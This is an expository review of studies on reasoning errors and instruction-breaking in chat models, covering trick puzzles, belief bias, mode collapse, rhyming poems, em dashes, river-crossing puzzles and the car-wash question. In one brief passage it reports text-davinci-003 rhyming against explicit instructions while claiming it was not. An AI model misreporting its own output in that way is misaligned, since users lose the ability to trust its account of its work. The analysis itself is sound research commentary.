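ChatGPT showed the most striking improvement. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested ten OpenAI models on 150 short problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one kind, something doubles in size every day and takes 60 days to fill a space, and the question is how many days it took to fill half the space. Many people say 30, but the right answer is 59, because the last doubling takes one day.

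Another kind is a small constraint puzzle. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier version of the study, includes one in which a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together and the food processor costs $40 more. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 priced the rice cooker at $160. That leaves $40 for the food processor, which would make it $120 cheaper than the rice cooker instead of $40 more expensive. The correct price is $80, and checking $160 against the question is enough to show that it is wrong.

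| | Right answers | The tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| People (455 participants) | 38% | 55% |

Hagendorff and colleagues also wrote 50 questions with a false premise, such as one that places a famous Barcelona church in another city and asks for its architect. The share of answers that caught the mistake rose from 18% for text-davinci-003 to 74% and then 88% for the two versions of ChatGPT.

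The model text-davinci-003 had already gone through RLHF and still got 95% of the 150 problems wrong. One round of preference training had not removed the error, so RLHF alone may not explain these gains.

The cause of the rise from 5% to 59% is uncertain. Hagendorff and colleagues report that OpenAI made ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning text-davinci-003 for conversation, so the two models were probably about the same size, and the rise probably came from further training rather than scale. That training included new demonstrations as well as new ratings, and it may have included many problems similar to those in the test. The second rise, from 59% to 96%, came with GPT-4, which had a different base model as well as different later training.

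Part of the improvement may have come from a habit of showing the work, which human raters could see and reward. Almost all of GPT-3.5's answers and 85% of GPT-4's included some reasoning before the result, whereas text-davinci-003 typically gave just the result. When the researchers told text-davinci-003 to use algebra, its score rose from 5% to 28%. But this habit can't explain the whole improvement, because when they told the ChatGPT models to give only the shortest possible answer, GPT-3.5 did about as well as before and GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 88%.

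Practice on similar problems is a plausible alternative explanation. Text-davinci-003's score on doubling problems rose from 12% to 92% when its prompt included seven solved examples. It could have learned only to subtract one from the number of days, without reasoning through the problem. A company might have made the same improvement permanent by including a few hundred such problems in its training demonstrations. This explanation is weaker for the questions with false premises, because they have no common formula.

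Hagendorff and Fabi's earlier study provides evidence that the tempting errors did not originate in preference training. BLOOM and LLaMA, two base models from outside OpenAI, gave the tempting answer to 56% and 63% of the questions. Much smaller models rarely gave it, but only because most of their answers made no sense. A model had to be good enough to recognise the kind of problem before the familiar wording could lead it to the wrong answer.

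They also changed the wording to remove the trap. Without the phrase "more than", text-davinci-003 solved all the price problems, and without the word "doubles" or "triples", it solved 98% of the growth problems. The edits made the problems easier, so this isn't as clean a test as replacing the lion, goat and cabbage with letters. Still, it suggests that familiar phrases caused most of the errors, rather than a lack of arithmetic ability.

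The exact scores should be treated with caution because ChatGPT's changed between the two studies. It answered 79.5% of 200 questions correctly in the earlier study and about 63% in the later one (59% on 150 problems and 74% on 50 false premises). The researchers had replaced some of the questions between the studies, and OpenAI may have updated the model. GPT-4's score hardly changed, so it seems to have been more consistent than ChatGPT as well as more accurate.

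### Biases that grew stronger

Other tests from the same year seemed to show the opposite. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions and found that several human-like biases were stronger after training.

One of the errors tested was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. From "All diamonds are gems" and "Some gems are transparent things", it doesn't follow that some diamonds are transparent, because the transparent gems might all be something else. People often accept the argument anyway because they know the conclusion is true. They find it easier to reject the same argument about invented things called zint and thade. Preference training might be expected to reduce this kind of invalid inference.

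The other bias in the table below is the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a gamble that is worth more on average. For example, most people take a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, which is worth $3,200 on average. This choice breaks no rule in the question, and a cautious person may have good reasons for it, so the certainty effect is less relevant here.

| Model | Training after the base model | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments | Certainty effect |
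|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| text-davinci-002 | Instructions | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| text-davinci-003 | Instructions and RLHF | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| T5 | None | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The belief bias score is the model's accuracy on arguments where everyday knowledge points to the right answer, minus its accuracy on arguments about invented things. A score of 0 means everyday knowledge made no difference.

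If Itzhak and colleagues labelled OpenAI's models correctly, most of the belief bias appeared with instruction training, before any RLHF. From text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, belief bias rose by only 0.02 for valid arguments and 0.10 for invalid ones, while the certainty effect rose much more. Flan-T5 showed strong belief bias after training only on example tasks, so human ratings weren't necessary to produce it.

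Sources disagree, however, about how text-davinci-002 was trained. Paul Christiano also described it as trained with supervised methods, but Hagendorff and colleagues state that OpenAI had used RLHF starting with that model. If Hagendorff and colleagues are right, the last step compares two models that had both learned from ratings, and the study can't separate the effect of ratings from that of demonstrations.

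A more basic problem with reading the scores as a decline in reasoning is that a model can reason badly and still show no bias. A model that calls every argument valid has a bias score of exactly zero, because its answers don't depend on what the argument is about. GPT-3's low scores may have a similar cause. The smallest models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested likewise avoided the tempting errors only because they didn't understand the questions. Itzhak and colleagues also scored the two groups differently, which could explain some of the gap. They took the trained models' answers from the text the models wrote, but for the base models they compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers.

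The scores do show that this elementary error was still common after RLHF, whether or not RLHF had made it worse. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a score of 0.65 means that text-davinci-003 correctly rejected at most 35% of the invalid arguments about invented things. It accepted the rest or gave some other wrong answer, even though its knowledge of the world had no bearing on those arguments.

### One small model and two larger ones

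Experiments on a single open model can keep its size and original training fixed. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović did this in 2024 with a 551-million-parameter model, which they trained with SFT and then a conservative form of DPO. They also added a small component that scored each candidate answer. When they used the scores to pick an answer, the model did better on tests of language, reading and common sense than models trained with SFT or DPO alone.

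This suggests that the model could recognise a good answer more often than it favoured writing one. If that applies to rule-following, developers may get more from a preference signal by using it to check answers than by using it only to change the model. But many of the "preferences" in this experiment came from an answer key, not human judgements. For most of the test tasks, the researchers paired the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. Human raters would provide a less reliable signal because they can prefer a fluent mistake. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović cite earlier work in which RLHF began to outperform SFT only in models with more than a billion parameters, so this small model's results may not carry over to larger ones.

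In the 2026 forecasting experiment by Merrill and colleagues, later training damaged forecasts of collapsing series differently at each size of Llama 3.1. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the typical forecast was no worse, but a large minority of forecasts became far worse. In the 405-billion-parameter model, the typical forecast also got worse. Increasing the model's size therefore did not remove the problem, and GPT-3's losses on DROP had likewise grown with size.

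These forecasts fail in much the same way as the answers to altered puzzles, because the model follows a familiar pattern despite other relevant information. They aren't constraint violations, though, since no rule in the question forbids a bad forecast. Merrill and colleagues found that this failure could happen even when a model could recall the relevant information and included it in its response. Asked about past episodes of hyperinflation, models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Yet when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, its response mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise them, then followed the trend anyway. Its central forecasts were about seven million times too high. This shows that a finished model can make the error, but not which stage of training was responsible, because the researchers had a base version to compare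 for Llama but not for Opus.

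## Can preference training itself make a model break instructions?

Preference training could leave elementary errors in place, and it could also cause them by teaching a model a habit strong enough to override the user's instructions. In the best-known suspected case, a model writes a rhyming poem when asked for one that doesn't rhyme, even though the request takes almost no skill to satisfy.

### The poems that kept rhyming

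By early 2024, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who has long experimented with machine-written poetry, had sent ChatGPT the prompt "write a non-rhyming poem" every week for about a year. He reported in a thread on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI, that ChatGPT almost always produced a ballad or rhyming four-line stanzas. When he objected, it rhymed again, even after correctly listing which of its words rhymed. He had flagged hundreds of these failures to OpenAI. He saw an occasional valid poem only after the latest update.

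Gwern showed that the task was easy by testing davinci-002, a much weaker OpenAI model that the company says was not trained to follow instructions. He prompted it with a line announcing a non-rhyming poem in free verse. It produced the title "PIZZA" and a few clumsy lines without rhymes, followed by a passage about facilitators arriving from around the world. Gwern then gave ChatGPT with GPT-4 the same line plus that title. It wrote five stanzas full of rhymes and near-rhymes, and all four lines of the last stanza ended on the same sound.

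Later in the thread, Gwern reported that ChatGPT had improved during 2024, from never getting the request right to getting it right closer to half the time. The model sometimes seemed to get worse before the next update improved it.

The long run of failures is the strongest part of this evidence. If ChatGPT failed 50 weekly attempts in a row, its success rate over the year was probably below 6%, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The later figure is much less certain. Gwern thought it took about ten attempts to get a meaningful sample, and five successes in ten are compatible with any true rate from 19% to 81%. He also judged the poems himself, OpenAI kept changing the product, and there is only one poem from davinci-002.

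Sawicki and colleagues (2023) report the same habit in *Bits of Grass*. They asked GPT models to write like Walt Whitman, who did not rhyme. When they told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the poems so far had rhymed in four-line stanzas and asked for something else, most of the new poems still had that form.

Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, collected about 5,700 poems from the same two models in 24 forms, including free verse. Over 80% of the model-written poems they sampled had end rhymes, compared with about half of the human ones. Four-line stanzas made up 60% of GPT-4's stanzas and 17% of the human poets'. The human sample had a different mix of forms, so the comparison is only approximate. GPT-4 followed some rules of form very well, so the trouble with rhyme was not a general inability to follow rules about poetry. Its sonnets almost always had 14 lines,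 while GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote several sonnets in a row.

### Hidden ability or missing ability?

Gwern argued that GPT-4 could write non-rhyming poems but that its later training hid the ability. Another commenter called the failure to avoid rhyme plain "unintelligence" and compared it to a word puzzle that GPT-4 also failed. The puzzle asks for a sequence of 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. The commenter argued that in both cases the model overlooks one constraint, and that it can check an answer but not produce one.

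Gwern was right that GPT-4 was able to write a non-rhyming poem. On 21 February 2024, a third commenter asked it for one in a new conversation and got rhymes. Pointing out the mistake did not help. In another conversation, the commenter first asked whether a rhyming poem would be a good response to such a request. GPT-4 said no, then wrote a poem that didn't rhyme. These few runs can't establish that the question made the difference.

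Gwern's argument from the weaker model, davinci-002, is less convincing. A model that is bad at rhyming will write non-rhyming poems whatever the prompt asks for, and Gwern remembered earlier models rhyming unconvincingly. To show that davinci-002 was following the instruction, he would also have had to ask it for a rhyming poem and see a difference. Davinci-002 also wasn't GPT-4's base model, so the two differed in much more than preference training.

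Two other OpenAI models allow a closer comparison. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came from the same base model, but only text-davinci-003 had gone through RLHF, according to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post by researchers at Conjecture. Text-davinci-002 had instead learned to imitate answers that people rated highly. In a comment on the post, Gwern wrote that text-davinci-003 kept rhyming against explicit instructions while claiming that it wasn't, whereas text-davinci-002 easily wrote other kinds of poem. This is the best support for his view that RLHF strengthened the habit of rhyming, but he gave no counts.

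In the same discussion, he wrote that he could easily prompt GPT-4 to write the poetry he wanted, but later added that this optimism had been misplaced. He didn't know whether updates had made GPT-4's poetry worse or whether its overall quality had dazzled him at first.

The other commenter suggested that fine-tuning might have destroyed whatever the model needed to answer correctly. Gwern replied that this would make GPT-4 less intelligent than GPT-3, and that such tuning is superficial and easy to undo. Part of the disagreement is about what "ability" means, since GPT-4 wrote a non-rhyming poem for some prompts but usually not for the plain request a user would naturally make.

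The commenter also proposed having models check the answers and reject the bad ones. This could work under either diagnosis, but only if the model sometimes writes a poem that doesn't rhyme. If one poem in 50 doesn't rhyme, a system that writes ten and keeps any valid one will succeed 18% of the time. If half don't rhyme, five attempts are enough 97% of the time. Gwern had found that just telling the model about its error was not enough.

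### Why would training teach a model to rhyme?

Gwern's explanation is that GPT models memorise many rhyming pairs without learning what a rhyme is, because they receive text in chunks, called tokens, that often hide how a word sounds. He thinks reinforcement learning then pushes the models towards safe answers, and inoffensive verse built on familiar pairs is safer than an experiment that a rater may dislike.

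This explains why the rhymes were so predictable, but it's less clear why a model would rhyme when asked not to. Ordinary prose broken into lines would seem even safer. Tokens can't be the whole cause either, since davinci-002 also takes them as input.

Raters' tastes may partly explain why chat models rhyme when asked not to. Gwern at first doubted that contractors would mark down a non-rhyming poem when the prompt had asked for one. He reconsidered after a public argument about ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve", which suggested that some of its style came from the raters' English. Raters can recognise rhyme at a glance, while good free verse is harder to judge. Another user reported that Anthropic's Claude did not have this habit. Gwern thought this was because its feedback came from an AI system applying written principles that do not cover rhyme. The evidence is informal, and OpenAI has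 not explained the failures.

This could have happened without raters ignoring the instruction. Most people who ask for a poem don't mention rhyme, and a rater who prefers a rhyming poem in those cases makes no mistake. But the model can then apply that learned preference to requests that forbid rhyme.

### How ratings narrow a model's answers

Mode collapse is a severe loss of variety in a model's answers. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern suggests that it persists because each answer looks good on its own, and people notice the sameness only when they read many of them.

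Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested this on versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They had an SFT model and an RLHF model each write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT summaries. RLHF summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. This is closer to what happened with the poems, where one style appeared whatever the request. Summaries of different posts did not become more alike when the researchers used the reward model only to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, so the reward model alone can't explain that effect. Strengthening the KL penalty made the summaries worse and even less varied.

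A model that gives narrower answers can still follow instructions. Kirk and colleagues also compared SFT and RLHF models on general instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The RLHF model did better, and its performance held up much better on prompts with several steps that all had to be completed. GPT-4 chose the better answer overall and didn't count completed steps, so this is only indirect evidence about constraints. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training makes models worse at following instructions in general.

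Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the narrowing to a bias in the ratings. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had scored as equally correct, and used base models to measure how typical each answer's wording was. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The researchers write this as:

reward of A = merit of A + α × log(base model's probability of A)

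The number α measures the taste for typical text. They estimated it at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the formula for the best solution, and assuming that training starts from the base model, gives:

new probability of A = (old probability of A)^(1 + α/β) × exp(merit of A/β) / Z

An exponent above 1 shifts probability from rare answers to likely ones. When many answers are equally good, as with jokes or stories, the most typical one gradually displaces the others. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more ratings doesn't help, because a reward model that predicts raters perfectly will reproduce their bias.

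The formula also shows when this bias could override an instruction. Suppose a user asks for no rhymes, but a rhyming poem is nine times as likely as a non-rhyming one before training. With α = 0.57, the rhyming poem gets a bonus of 0.57 × log 9, or about 1.25 points. Training then makes the non-rhyming poem more likely only if raters would choose it more than 78% of the time when both poems sounded equally familiar. The 78% is only illustrative, because the researchers estimated α from the average probability per token, not from whole poems.

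A careful rater would probably reach 78% for an instruction this plain. A preference for typical text is therefore most likely to make a model break an instruction when raters overlook the instruction, or when such instructions are so rare in the ratings that the model learns the habit from other prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems from matched checkpoints of Tülu 3, on a scale where 100% is the maximum. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Preference training nearly halved the variety, but SFT had already cut it by more than half.

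They then asked the model for several poems at once, each with its probability. With this prompt, the score stayed near 30% at every later stage, and after DPO it was about two thirds of the base model's. Users could still get most of the variety by asking differently, which supports Gwern's view that such training hides more variety than it destroys.

Studies disagree about which training stage causes the problem. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story about a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data, so a habit can also come directly from training text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT can make answers either too uniform or too varied, depending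 on the model and the data.

The Conjecture researchers found no consistent loss of variety from RLHF. But they mostly asked models for random numbers and measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the next token. Gwern objected that a model can have many options at every word and still end every story the same way. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in the next token from variety in whole answers, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

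Length may work like typicality. Kirk and colleagues note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers than other models. If raters like fuller answers to ordinary questions, a model can learn to write at length even when asked for one sentence. Later updates can reverse this habit, though, as when GPT-4's answers to the prime number questions became shorter in 2023.

### ChatGPT and the em dash

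Punctuation is a cleaner test than poetry because a program can count it. Many people came to see the em dash, or long dash, as a sign of machine-written text. Users complained that ChatGPT kept using it after they told it to stop.

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words. When Freeburg asked for flowing prose without headings, bullet points or bold text, these features vanished or nearly vanished from every model's essays, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words. When told not to use em dashes, it used 3.9, more than the average of 3.2 in eight published human essays. DeepSeek V3 went from 7.0 with no instruction to 1.6 when told not to use them.

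The instruction cut GPT-4.1's em dashes by almost two thirds, but a typical essay would still break the rule about four times. The model is unlikely to lack the ability to comply, since a comma or a full stop can replace almost any em dash.

Freeburg thinks models pick up the tendency from web text full of structural dashes and that RLHF then amplifies it, because raters like prose that looks well organised. He didn't measure raters' tastes, and his results show that later training can also remove the tendency. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, probably no more than a handful in all, and the chat version used none. Drucker (2026) reports in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* that Mustafa Ocal, an AI researcher at Florida International University, puts more weight on the original text. Ocal thinks models learn the tendency from prose that counts heavily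 in their training.

On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" if users ban em dashes in their custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations. The chatbot ignored the instruction before that, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* adds that the same request in an ordinary message might still fail. Altman gave no success rates, but if compliance depends on where the user types the rule, the model can evidently avoid em dashes.

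The evidence on 2026 models is mixed. In February and March 2026, Freeburg tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and some still used em dashes under an explicit ban. By September, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 had cut its em dashes by 99%, according to an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026). The analysis compared articles by models and people on 9,974 topics and also found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did.

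Graphite did not ask the models to avoid any of these habits, so its figures describe what Opus 5.5 does by default. A model that rarely uses em dashes will obey a ban on them even if it has not become better at obeying bans. Neither analysis covered non-rhyming poems, so it is unclear whether 2026 models reliably write them on request.

### From broken instructions to errors of logic

A learned habit is a good explanation when an instruction is easy to follow but conflicts with something the model does by default, as with the rhymes and the em dashes. It is a weaker explanation when the instruction is hard to follow, as with the 20-word sequence or a request for ten films that meet several conditions, because the model may fail to find a valid answer.

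Fixing errors of logic usually requires such work too. A model can drop an em dash and keep the idea around it, but if it drops the goat-first plan, it has to find another plan. Models can also give the familiar wrong answer without preference training, as BLOOM and LLaMA often did on trick questions. Kirk and colleagues found about the same "logical" variety in SFT and RLHF models, but their experiment can't settle whether RLHF affects logic, because it measured how often answers contradict or imply one another, not whether their reasoning is valid.

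Ratings could still reinforce a familiar mistake. The table uses the earlier model, which solves the lion puzzle 30% of the time before training, and adds a preference for typical text with α = 0.57. The calculation is rough and treats all goat-first plans as one answer.

| How often raters would prefer the right answer if both sounded equally familiar | β | Model right afterwards, no taste for typical text | Model right afterwards, α = 0.57 |
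|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 79% | 70% |
| 90% | 0.1 | Almost always | Almost always |
| 55% | 1 | 34% | 24% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 76% | 2% |

Raters' preference for familiar text does little harm if they reliably notice the broken rule. If they barely notice it, that preference makes training lower the model's accuracy instead of raising it, and under a weak KL penalty the model almost stops giving the right answer. The raters may also never have seen an altered river crossing. In that case, the model's habit of giving the familiar solution would come from their ratings of ordinary puzzles, where they rightly prefer that solution.

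## What have altered puzzles and unstated requirements shown about chat models?

In tests from 2023 to 2026, finished chat models kept giving familiar answers to questions that had been altered. Some tests use puzzles with explicit rules, and others use everyday questions that leave the main requirement unstated. Both kinds have produced striking failures, but checking the questions changed how several of the best-known results should be interpreted.

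### Ladies, tigers and chairs

In March 2023, Lin, Shou and Chen (*Using Language Models For Knowledge Acquisition in Natural Language Reasoning Problems*) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on logic puzzles, mostly adapted from a 1982 book by Raymond Smullyan. In the first puzzle, each of two rooms holds either a lady or a tiger. According to the sign on Room I, that room holds a lady and the other a tiger. According to the sign on Room II, one room holds a lady and the other a tiger. Exactly one sign is true. If the first sign were true, the second would be too, so the first must be false and the second true. The lady is therefore in Room II.

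ChatGPT answered Room II, but only by assuming something the puzzle doesn't state. Its answer also included the claim that if the first sign were true, the second would be false. Lin and colleagues then retold the puzzle as a story about two chairs belonging to Lisa or Kate. ChatGPT set out the two cases correctly but didn't rule out the impossible one, and concluded that the information was ambiguous. The researchers suspected that the original puzzle and its answer had been in the training data, so ChatGPT produced Room II without being able to justify it. Familiar wording may have helped here, but it led GPT-4 to the wrong plan in the lion puzzle.

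GPT-4 also chose the right room, but it checked only two of the four ways to fill the rooms. It did worse on a puzzle about a club whose members all ski, climb mountains or both. Skiers like snow, Tony likes rain and snow, and Mike dislikes whatever Tony likes. Mike therefore dislikes snow, so he can't be a skier and must be a climber. GPT-4 inferred that Mike likes rain, which contradicts the puzzle, and gave the third member, John, as its answer.

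Lin and colleagues concluded that neither model was competent at logical reasoning. They recommended using language models to translate a puzzle into formal logic and leaving the deduction to a theorem prover. But the translations also had errors. GPT-4 sometimes turned the statement that each room holds a lady or a tiger, but not both, into a contradiction. The researchers had noticed that answers varied between attempts, but after the first few puzzles they asked each question only once. The study therefore shows that models trained with RLHF could still make invalid inferences, but not how often.

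### A river that nobody could cross

The next well-known dispute concerned reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested several such models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. They gave each model 25 attempts at each size and used simulators to check every move. Ordinary chat models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on the hardest. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they were well below their length limit. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

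One of the puzzles was a larger variant of the farmer's river crossing. Several actors, each with an agent, must cross a river in a boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present. In Apple's version, the boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more. The models seldom managed more than five valid moves.

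Critics pointed out that with a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, because the rule allows very few arrangements. If agents are on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as his or her own agent. So after each crossing, either all the agents are on one bank or the group is divided into complete pairs.

Suppose there are six pairs. Six agents can't fit in the boat together, so at some point the group must divide into complete pairs. This first happens when agents cross to join actors already on the far bank. At most three agents can cross at once, so the far bank then has at most three pairs.

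Someone must now row back. If all the agents on the far bank return, the group loses its progress. The only other safe choice is for one complete pair to return, since two pairs don't fit in the boat. That leaves at most two pairs on the far bank and at least four on the near bank. Sending one pair across again only restores the previous arrangement. The only way forward is for all the agents on the near bank to cross together, but there are at least four of them and the boat holds three. With five pairs, only three agents are left on the near bank, so they fit in the boat.

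A boat that holds four removes the difficulty for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross and one pair returns, so each round trip leaves one more pair on the far bank.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment using only solvable versions of the puzzle, and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat that holds three.

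Solution length can't explain this pattern. Five pairs can cross in 11 trips with a boat for three, while 100 pairs need 197 trips if they follow the routine for a boat for four. But the longer solution repeats one simple step, so solving it depends more on careful execution than on search. The 100-pair result disproves the idea that models fail whenever a puzzle gets large, but it is weaker evidence that they can find an unfamiliar plan.

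The replication used a different model from those Apple had tested, so it did not disprove Apple's findings about those models. It also supported part of Apple's case. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for just a few moves at a time, and it still failed consistently once there were about eight disks. This counts against some critics' suggestion that models failed on tall stacks only because the full answer was too long to write out.

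The River Crossing failures Apple reported with four or five pairs are evidence of bad reasoning, but those with six or more pairs are not, because no valid plan existed. A model given an impossible version should ideally say that the puzzle has no solution. Offering a plan anyway is the mistake GPT-4 made with the five-litre and ten-litre jars. But a score that counts only completed crossings is the same whether a model recognises the impossibility or breaks the rules.

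### Checking every move

Later puzzle tests also used programs to check answers. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. Their program accepted a river crossing only if every trip was legal and everyone reached the far bank. They counted a complete plan that broke a rule as a failure, and an answer with no complete or readable plan as a collapse. The distinction is useful because a model that gives up has not necessarily broken a rule.

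Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained stable on River Crossing. The other four models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often collapsed from the second level on. Utsho and colleagues attributed these collapses to inconsistent judgements about which crossings were safe.

Success on one kind of puzzle didn't guarantee success on another. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the highest level of Rubik's Cube, but it struggled with River Crossing. GPT-5 Pro did well on River Crossing but collapsed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers took these gaps as a sign that the models rely on methods specific to each puzzle. Another possible reason is that levels aren't equally hard across puzzles, since the researchers matched them by judgement.

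*RiddleBench* (Halder, Saji and colleagues, 2026) tested models available in August 2025 on 1,737 puzzles from practice papers for Indian government exams. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, solved 69%. Most models did worst on seating puzzles, in which people must sit around a table or in a row according to a list of rules. A common error was to seat the first few people correctly, then break an early rule when placing someone later.

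These scores probably understate what the models could do, because Halder and colleagues limited the models' reasoning to 8,192 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which writes long reasoning, solved only 13% of the seating puzzles, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, solved 45%. In a related experiment, another reasoning model had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, and in 55% of cases it reached the limit before choosing.

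The researchers also asked that second model, Qwen QwQ 32B, to judge its own faulty reasoning. It identified the fault in 17% of cases, approved the reasoning in 68%, and reached the limit in the rest. The problem seen when GPT-4 repeated its goat-first plan therefore extends beyond one early chat. QwQ, at least, was unreliable at checking answers, even though checking is usually easier than finding a solution.

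### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a much simpler question became the best-known test of elementary reasoning. A Mastodon user named Kevin asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking. That answer misses the unstated requirement that the car has to be at the car wash.

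Within days, Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that provides access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 of them. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. He reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 models chose "drive", the right answer, on a single run. He then ran every model ten more times. Five were right all ten times, 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

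The five were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Newer models didn't always do better. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right.

Even a correct answer could rest on bad reasoning. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the next ten runs, it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's response included the point that an automatic car wash might require driving the car in, but its answer was still "walk".

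Some people suspected that humans would fail too, so Opper arranged for 10,000 people to answer the same question with the same two buttons, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich wrote that people had done better than 48 of the 53 models, but his own figures give 46, because seven models scored 80% or more. The result partly supports both sides, since most models scored lower than the people did, but more than a quarter of the people also gave the answer that the models' critics called absurd.

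Opper later put the question to 35 models, including some released in April 2026, and reported in *I Want to Wash My Car* that 22 recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended driving, but the newer Claude Opus 4.7 recommended walking. So did Grok 4, which had been right ten times out of ten in February. Because each model answered only once, the poll can't show whether any of them had become better or worse.

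### Did the question leave something out?

The main objection to the test was that it doesn't state where the car is. If the car is already at the car wash, the user should walk. The blog post *The Car Wash Test* replied that people normally assume the ordinary situation unless told otherwise. Here, that means the user is with the car and the car works.

The models' explanations also weaken the objection. Most of the wrong answers justified walking as a way to save time and fuel, with no suggestion that the car might already be there. Many mentioned the trouble of starting the car and parking it, which makes sense only if the car is with the user. The ambiguity therefore better explains why some people pressed "walk" than why most of the models answered wrongly.

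One user reported that GPT-5.2 recommended walking but switched to driving when the question added that the car was at home. The original question may have been ambiguous, or the extra sentence may have supplied something the model should have inferred. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such reminders with 97 everyday questions. For example, they added to one version of a question about moving a couch that the couch was far too heavy to carry. For comparison, they added an irrelevant detail, the couch's grey fabric, to another version. The relevant detail raised the share of right answers by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant one for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, by 11 or 12 points more for two other models, and by at most seven points more for the remaining seven, most of which had little room to improve.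 The irrelevant detail alone made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the content of the reminder, not just from the longer question.

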